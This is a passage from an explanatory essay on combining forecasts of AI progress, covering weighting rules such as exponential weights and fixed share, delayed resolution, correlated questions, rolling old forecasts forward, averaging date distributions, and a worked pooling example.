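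Suppose A has a long record and an adjusted score of 12, *h* is 0.7, and B averages 15 points on the questions it answers. Then *k* is 71:

| Questions B has answered | Adjusted score without A's record | Adjusted score with A's record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.4 |
| 30 | 6.8 | 10.4 |
| 300 | 13.4 | 13.7 |

Inheritance matters a lot in the first weeks and hardly at all after 300 questions. The 0.7 is a guess. Past upgrades that kept the same prompt and search tool, such as those of the Metaculus in-house bots, would give a better value.

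A's calibration factor should not carry over to B, because models can need different corrections. In the study of cancer trials, DeepSeek gave a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from always forecasting the overall completion rate, until recalibration improved it to 0.148. The other three models beat 0.193 without correction. Until B has resolved questions of its own, a factor of 1, meaning no correction, is safer.

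ForecastBench ranks a new system on its own results, adding it to the main leaderboard 50 days after its first forecast so that enough questions have resolved for a stable ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute also publishes a preliminary leaderboard, which a system joins once 225 of its questions drawn from data series, such as share prices, have resolved. This usually takes about ten days, and the institute's own analysis suggests that these early rankings hold up well. The early rankings provide less evidence about skill on AI milestones, which require more judgment about unprecedented events. A pool that needs a new version's forecasts on the first day has to give it some starting weight before either ranking is available.

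### Exponential weights

Online learning, a branch of machine learning, offers rules that update weights automatically after each question resolves. Researchers in this field call the forecasters *experts*. The basic rule, exponential weights, multiplies each forecaster's weight by

e^(−*η* × loss)

and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The learning rate *η* controls how fast they change. If the loss is the log score with its sign reversed and *η* is 1, the multiplier is simply the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose two forecasters with equal weights give an event 80% and 40%. If it happens, their weights become two-thirds and one-third.

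The rule comes with a guarantee about *regret*, the aggregate's total loss minus that of the best single forecaster. The proof for the log score is short:

1. Multiply together the probabilities the aggregate gave to every outcome that occurred. With these weights, the product equals the average of the forecasters' own products, using their starting weights.
2. If *N* forecasters start with equal weights, that average is at least 1/*N* of the best forecaster's product.
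3. Taking logarithms, the regret is at most ln *N*.

As Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) note, this limit doesn't grow with the number of questions. With 16 forecasters the total regret is at most 2.8, or 0.006 a question over 500 questions. The guarantee holds for any questions in any order, even if an opponent picks them to hurt the aggregate's score. If the forecasts stay the same, shuffling the questions doesn't change the aggregate's total log score. But the guarantee is only that the aggregate will do nearly as well as the best forecaster, so if all 16 miss the same breakthrough, the aggregate will miss it too.

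### Fixed share

Exponential weights can be slow to adjust when a forecaster changes. Suppose forecaster A assigns 70% probability to the correct outcome on each of 100 questions, and forecaster C assigns 60%. A's weight is then about 5 million times C's. If a silent update makes A the weaker forecaster, with the figures reversed, C needs another 100 questions to match A's weight.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, deal with this by letting the best forecaster change from one stretch of questions to the next. Their fixed-share rule adds a step after each exponential update. As IISc's *Lecture 10 Scribe Notes* (2015) set it out, each forecaster keeps a share 1 − *α* of its updated weight, and the rule divides the rest equally among everyone:

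new weight = (1 − *α*) × updated weight + *α* × average updated weight

If *α* is 1%, C still has about 3% of the weight after its 100 bad questions, and it overtakes A after 19 good ones.

This flexibility weakens the guarantee. Lecture notes from CWI, a Dutch research centre for mathematics and computer science, explain that fixed share is equivalent to running exponential weights on every possible sequence of forecasters. The regret is then at most the negative logarithm of the best sequence's starting weight. For 16 forecasters, 500 questions, an *α* of 1% and four changes of the best forecaster, that weight is

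1/16 × (0.01/16)⁴ × 0.9906⁴⁹⁵

The limit on regret is therefore about 37, or 0.074 a question. On Metaculus's scale that is 7.4 points, more than the 5.7-point gap between the highest and lowest averages among the top ten bots in spring 2026. The actual regret may be much smaller, but the guarantee alone isn't enough to conclude that fixed share would beat an equally weighted average of those ten bots' forecasts.

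### Sleeping experts

Both rules assume that every forecaster answers every question. *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, by Freund, Schapire and colleagues, lets forecasters skip questions. It calls the forecasters that answer "awake" and the others "asleep". The aggregate uses only the awake forecasters. The update shifts weight among them without changing their combined weight, and sleeping forecasters keep their weights.

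Suppose three forecasters have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third is asleep. If the other two give 70% and 40%, the aggregate is (0.5 × 70% + 0.3 × 40%) / 0.8 = 58.75%. If the event happens, their weights become 0.596 and 0.204, which still add up to 0.8, and the third stays at 0.2.

With equal starting weights and the log score, the aggregate's regret against any forecaster is again at most ln *N* on the questions that forecaster answered. A bot can't gain weight by skipping hard questions, but it may still gain a lot on easy ones if it answers them better than the aggregate does.

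A new model version is like a "sleeping" expert, one that has made no forecasts so far, except that nobody knew in advance that it would exist. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) handles such arrivals and counts regret from the newcomer's first question. If a new version, B, is the only forecaster to arrive at question 200 and the pool continues to question 500, one of the paper's rules limits the pool's regret against B to at most 7.3 under the log score, or 0.024 per question.

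That rule treats B as unrelated to A. We could instead pass A's weight to B and treat the two as one forecaster. The original limit of ln *N* then applies to their combined record, but it no longer limits how far we can fall behind B alone. If B is much better than A was, entering B separately offers better protection.

### When the answers come late

These rules update their weights only when questions resolve. If 200 questions open this year and all resolve in 2028, every weight stays at its starting value until then, whatever the learning rate.

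Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2019), in *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback*, calculated what delay does to the guarantee. For losses between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score, the best learning rate in their formula limits the regret to about

√[½ × *T* × (1 + 2*D*) × ln *N*]

Here *T* is the number of questions and *D* is how many later questions open before each one resolves. For 16 forecasters and 200 questions, the limit is 0.083 per question with no delay and 0.53 when *D* is 20. A guarantee of 0.53 is useless, since always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

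Long-range questions about AI can also resolve after the version that forecast them has been replaced. Over a two-year question, the owner may change versions several times. The old version's score can still affect the current version's weight through inheritance, but the effect shrinks with every replacement. If each new version inherits 70% of the last one's adjusted score, only 17% is left after five replacements.

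## Pooling forecasts of AI progress

Waiting years for answers to questions about AI progress is a bigger problem because the answers tend to be correlated, so each one adds less new information. Suppose we have thirty questions about whether models will pass various scores in mathematics, coding and research by the end of the year. If one new training method improves all three skills, most of them will resolve Yes for the same reason.

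The formula for the effective number of forecasters also works for questions, if *r* is the correlation between their outcomes. Thirty questions carry as much information as 4.4 independent ones when *r* is 0.2, and as much as 7.7 when *r* is 0.1.

Suppose a forecaster gave all thirty questions a 50% chance and 24 resolved Yes. If the questions were independent, that 80% share would be 3.3 standard errors above the forecast, which is strong evidence of bias. With an *r* of 0.2 it is only 1.3 standard errors above, so progress may just have been fast that year. Someone who multiplies the correction by *n*/(*n* + *k*), with a *k* of 10, should therefore use the effective number of questions as *n* and apply 31% of the correction, not the 75% they would get with an *n* of thirty.

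Skill weights have the same problem, because after a year of fast progress, the forecasters who always expect fast progress will have the best scores. Questions from other years would test forecasters better than more questions from the same year.

### Metaculus's record on AI

In 2023, Metaculus reviewed its forecasts on 64 yes/no questions about AI and 88 that asked for a number or a date. It scored the number and date forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which treats each one as many yes/no forecasts ("will it be at most *x*?") and averages their Brier scores over the range of *x*.

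| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes/no questions | CRPS, 88 numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Weighted by record and extremized | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline with no knowledge | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The crowd beat the baseline on both kinds of question, but only modestly on yes/no questions. A median forecast scored much better, at 0.121, on Sevilla's 899 Metaculus questions on all subjects. An earlier analysis of a small subset of the AI questions had put the community's score at 0.237, close to the score for always saying 50%.

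Metaculus also simulated the effect of luck and found that even a perfectly calibrated community prediction would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The simulation assumed that the 64 questions resolved independently. If many of them depended on the pace of AI, scores would usually vary more, and the record would be even weaker evidence about calibration. The questions were probably less alike than thirty benchmark questions would be, because they covered laws, funding and company strategy as well as capabilities. Because of that mix, a good score on them doesn't show that the crowd can predict capabilities.

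Skill weighting and extremizing together improved the yes/no forecasts but slightly worsened the numerical ones. Metaculus explained in the comments that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst numerical questions, and extremizing increased that overconfidence. I would be especially reluctant to extremize forecasts of when a milestone will arrive.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

More recent scores mostly show that people underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts that he and others made for a panel on AI progress. FrontierMath tests hard mathematics and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. The time horizon is the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

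| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel about both benchmarks. AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

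The first three rows of the table all measure what the same few models can do, so together they count as closer to one independent surprise than to three.

Other forecasts did better, or erred in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were mostly accurate, but the median for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 points too low. Respondents' reasons suggest that some didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and that many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews an older survey in which AI experts placed six milestones too early and six too late.

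*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Raising every forecast of AI progress would have made the superforecasters' forecasts more accurate and *AI 2027* less accurate. To correct for bias, we need to measure it separately for each forecaster, but few have enough resolved questions for that. According to Alexander, some experts don't think that forecasting AI is a special problem.

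### An outdated picture of AI

Out-of-date training data can lead language models to underestimate AI progress. In training data that ends in December 2025, the best FrontierMath score would be about 40%. Suppose that in September 2026 someone asks a model trained on this data, with no search tool, whether AI will pass 90% by the end of the year. The model can only answer yes by predicting a 50-point rise, even though that rise has already happened.

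Every model has a training cutoff, so this error would bias all their forecasts in the same direction. Averaging can't remove a constant error, and it doesn't show up in error correlations.

It is unclear how large the effect is, because people have no training cutoff and made the same mistake. Todd gives two reasons for the errors in his early forecasts. He couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that on the usual curve of benchmark scores, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A model with fully up-to-date information could make both errors.

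We can't separate the effect of the cutoff from these other causes using the human scores above, but we could with an experiment. We would run each model without a search tool on a set of open AI questions, once with only today's date and once with a page listing the current best benchmark scores, the newest models, and the longest tasks they complete. The difference between the two sets of forecasts would be the effect of outdated information. Repeating the experiment with questions on elections or oil prices would show whether outdated information hurts forecasts about AI more than forecasts on other topics.

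We can run part of this check before any question resolves. Before asking for a forecast, we ask the model for today's best score on the benchmark. If its answer is 40% and the true figure is 94%, its forecast isn't worth pooling until we give it the facts. Even then its forecast may change too little, as the smaller models' forecasts did when Yuan, Ding and Vlachos gave them news.

### Rolling an old forecast forward

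A forecast with a deadline goes out of date even when there is no news, because part of its window has passed. Suppose someone gave a milestone a 50% chance within 24 months, and after 12 months it has not happened. If the milestone is equally likely to arrive in any month it has not yet arrived (a constant *hazard*), the chance of getting through 24 months without it is 0.5. The chance of getting through 12 is √0.5, or 0.71. That leaves a 29% chance for the remaining year. In general,

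rolled-forward probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(time left / original time)

Recency weighting doesn't make this correction. If we give the old 50% forecast half the weight of a new 29% forecast, the average is 36%, even though the two forecasters may agree completely.

The 29% depends on a constant hazard. A forecaster who expected progress to speed up might have put 10% on the first year and 40% on the second. After a first year without the milestone, the chance for the second is 40/90, or 44%. Another forecaster might have been unsure about the hazard, thinking the true 24-month chance was equally likely to be 80% or 20%. A year without the milestone is evidence for the lower figure, so this forecaster should now put 25% on the second year.

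So the same original 50% can become 25%, 29% or 44%. To avoid guessing, we should ask for a probability for each year at the start. If *F* is the forecaster's probability that the milestone arrives by a given date, the rolled-forward figure is

[*F*(deadline) − *F*(today)] / [1 − *F*(today)]

An AI forecaster can give the yearly figures in the same answer. If a crowd gave only one number, assuming a constant hazard is a reasonable stopgap.

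Rolling a forecast forward accounts for elapsed time and for the milestone not having arrived, but not for other news. Lifland and Kokotajlo also used partial progress. *AI 2027* had placed the step from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. They calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, that step would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the same arithmetic gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. Before allowing for AI that speeds up its own development, they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would push the dates back.

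### Averaging dates

Many forecasts of AI progress are distributions over dates. Suppose two forecasters give bell curves for the same milestone, one centered on 2028 and the other on 2040, each with a standard deviation of two years.

We can average the forecasts' probabilities for each date, or average their *quantiles*, the dates by which each forecast reaches a 10% chance, a 50% chance and so on. We could also take the log-odds mean of their cumulative probabilities at each date.

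| What we average | Median | Chance by 2031 | Chance between 2032 and 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 2034 | 47% | 2% |
| Quantiles | 2034 | 7% | 68% |
| Log-odds | 2034 | 0.7% | 93% |

Averaging probabilities keeps both peaks. The other two methods produce a single peak at 2034, a year that both forecasters consider very unlikely. The log-odds mean is the most extreme because the second forecaster gives the milestone a chance of about 1 in 300,000 by 2031, and such a small probability pulls the average log-odds down sharply. Real forecasts have longer tails, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

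Someone deciding whether to prepare for 2031 could get 47% or 7%, depending on whether we average the forecasters' probabilities or their quantiles. If the forecasters hold different theories, for example that AI will soon automate its own research or that it will run into a long bottleneck, then one of them is probably roughly right and we should average probabilities. Averaging quantiles is better for forecasts that differ only by noise. Ten runs of one model might have medians scattered between 2029 and 2032, and averaging their probabilities would add that scatter to the forecast's uncertainty. I would average quantiles across the runs of one AI forecaster and probabilities across forecasters, after checking that the runs don't themselves split into two distinct groups.

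Forecast dates need to be the same statistic, such as the median, before they are averaged. The most likely year, or mode, usually comes before the median, because a milestone can be delayed by decades but can't arrive before today. In a lognormal distribution with a median five years away and a σ of 0.8, the mode is 2.6 years away and the mean is 6.9. *AI 2027* depicted its authors' modal scenario. Press reports later confused their modal dates with their medians, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

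Forecasts also differ in which milestone they predict. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. The group's November forecasts are for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which is a harder milestone to reach, so the two sets of dates should not be plotted on one line.

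Some forecasts also carry a condition. The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone 60% without a slowdown and 15% with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance. The figure to pool with ordinary forecasts is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 15% = 49%

AI forecasters' answers to conditional questions may need checking. Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

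### November 2026

On November 5, 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

Five days later the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported almost no change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a slowdown. Previously Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change. They calculated that it implied AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of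 their model had given that speedup less than a 4% chance by November.

They checked the new date with several methods, most of which pointed to 2027 or mid-2028. One method selects the runs of their existing model that match METR's estimate, two use staff members' reports of how much AI helps them, and another extends a graph from Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff overrate how much AI helps them, several of these methods will give dates that are too early, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

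The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, links the new expert forecasts to AI speeding up AI research, which METR had measured. Sentinel and the AI Futures Project therefore probably responded to the same evidence, but this doesn't establish that Sentinel relied on METR's report.

Suppose both groups raised their probability of a milestone from 20% to 43%, which implies evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. If they read the same report, the pooled forecast should be 43%. If they had independent evidence of that strength, it should be 69%. Mistaking shared evidence for independent evidence adds 0.07 to the expected Brier score, and so does the reverse mistake, so the choice depends on which case is more likely.

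I would count the two shifts as one unless Sentinel can point to separate evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many people shifted for the same reason that month. Cotra wrote *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) the day after METR's report came out, without having seen the unredacted version, and thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. The underlying evidence is also hard to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

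Both groups can stay in the average even though we count their shifts only once. They started from different dates and may have different reasons for those dates. We risk double-counting if we extremize the average, or if we raise our own forecast once for the report and again for each group that reacted to it.

An AI forecaster with a search tool can make the second mistake within a single run, because its search results may include METR's report and a dozen reactions to it. To test for this, we give the model the report alone, then the report with the reactions. If the forecast rises further, we check whether the reactions contained any new facts.

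### A worked pool

All the numbers in this example are invented. It is December 1, 2026, and the question is whether AI will reach a milestone by the end of 2027. Six models each made ten runs on November 1 and ten more today. A1 and A2 are versions of one company's model. D's owner switched to a new version during November. E has no search tool, and its training data ends in 2025. A human crowd answered once, on June 1.

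| Forecaster | November 1 | December 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 (average of ten runs) | 30% | 40% |
| A2 | 34% | 44% |
| B | 25% | 33% |
| C | 40% | 50% |
| D | 20% | 35% (new version) |
| E | 12% | 12% |
| Human crowd, from June 1 | 40% | 40% |

A plain mean of the sixty runs and the crowd's forecast gives 27.0% in November and 35.7% in December, a rise of almost 9 percentage points.

To do better, we first merge the runs, as in the table, and then merge A1 and A2 by averaging their log-odds. That leaves five model families and a crowd.

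Next we align the information dates. We save the other models' search results for each month and put them in E's prompt, which changes its forecasts to 22% and 30%. We can't rerun the crowd, so we adjust its June 1 forecast for the time left before the deadline. It falls from 40% with 19 months left to 31% with 14 and 29% with 13.

| Forecaster | November 1 | December 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 32% | 42% |
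| B | 25% | 33% |
| C | 40% | 50% |
| D | 20% | 35% |
| E, with saved search results | 22% | 30% |
| Human crowd, rolled forward | 31% | 29% |
| **Aggregate** | **28.9%** | **34.3%** |

The aggregate is a log-odds mean with 60% of the weight on the five models together and 40% on the crowd. These weights come from the earlier formula for two forecasters. Suppose that all six are calibrated and equally accurate, and that on past questions with the same outcome, log-odds had a correlation of 0.8 between models and 0.5 between a model and the crowd. If one forecaster's noise has a variance of 1, the noise in the models' mean has a variance of (1 + 4 × 0.8)/5 = 0.84. The models' weight is then

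(1 − 0.5) / (0.84 + 1 − 2 × 0.5) = 0.60

The crowd forecast gets far more than a sixth of the weight because it has less in common with the models' forecasts than they have with each other. We can average the log-odds here because no forecast is extreme. An arithmetic mean of the probabilities with the same weights would give 34.6%.

We chose not to extremize the aggregate because we don't know which reference value to push it away from. The correlations imply an extremizing factor of 1.42, which would lower the aggregate from 34% to 28% if the reference value were 50%, but raise it to 50% if the reference value were 10%.

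Then we shuffle the rows of the spreadsheet and run the calculation again. It should still give 34.3%, because every step uses a forecast's model family and information date, not its row position. If the answer changes, the code is probably keeping the last row for each forecaster regardless of date.

To see how much of the rise comes from news, we rerun D's old version on December's evidence, and it forecasts 26%. Using 26% instead of the new version's 35% lowers the December aggregate to 33.2%. News and the passing of time therefore account for about 4 points of the rise since November, and D's new version for about 1. If the news was METR's report, the models' rises all reflect one piece of evidence.

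The plain mean of all 61 rows came close to the final aggregate in December, but only because its errors happened to cancel out. E's outdated 12% pulled the mean down, while giving almost no weight to the crowd, which was less optimistic than most of the models once rolled forward, pushed it up. The plain mean also overstated the month's rise by more than half.

The crowd's forecast is the weakest remaining figure, because rolling it forward adds no news from after June. If the crowd had responded to November's news as the unchanged models did, its forecast would have risen from 31% to 40%, and the December aggregate would be 39%. A dashboard could publish 34%, note that the crowd last answered in June, and show 39% as the likely figure if people reacted to the news as the models did. A new survey of the crowd would show which figure is closer.
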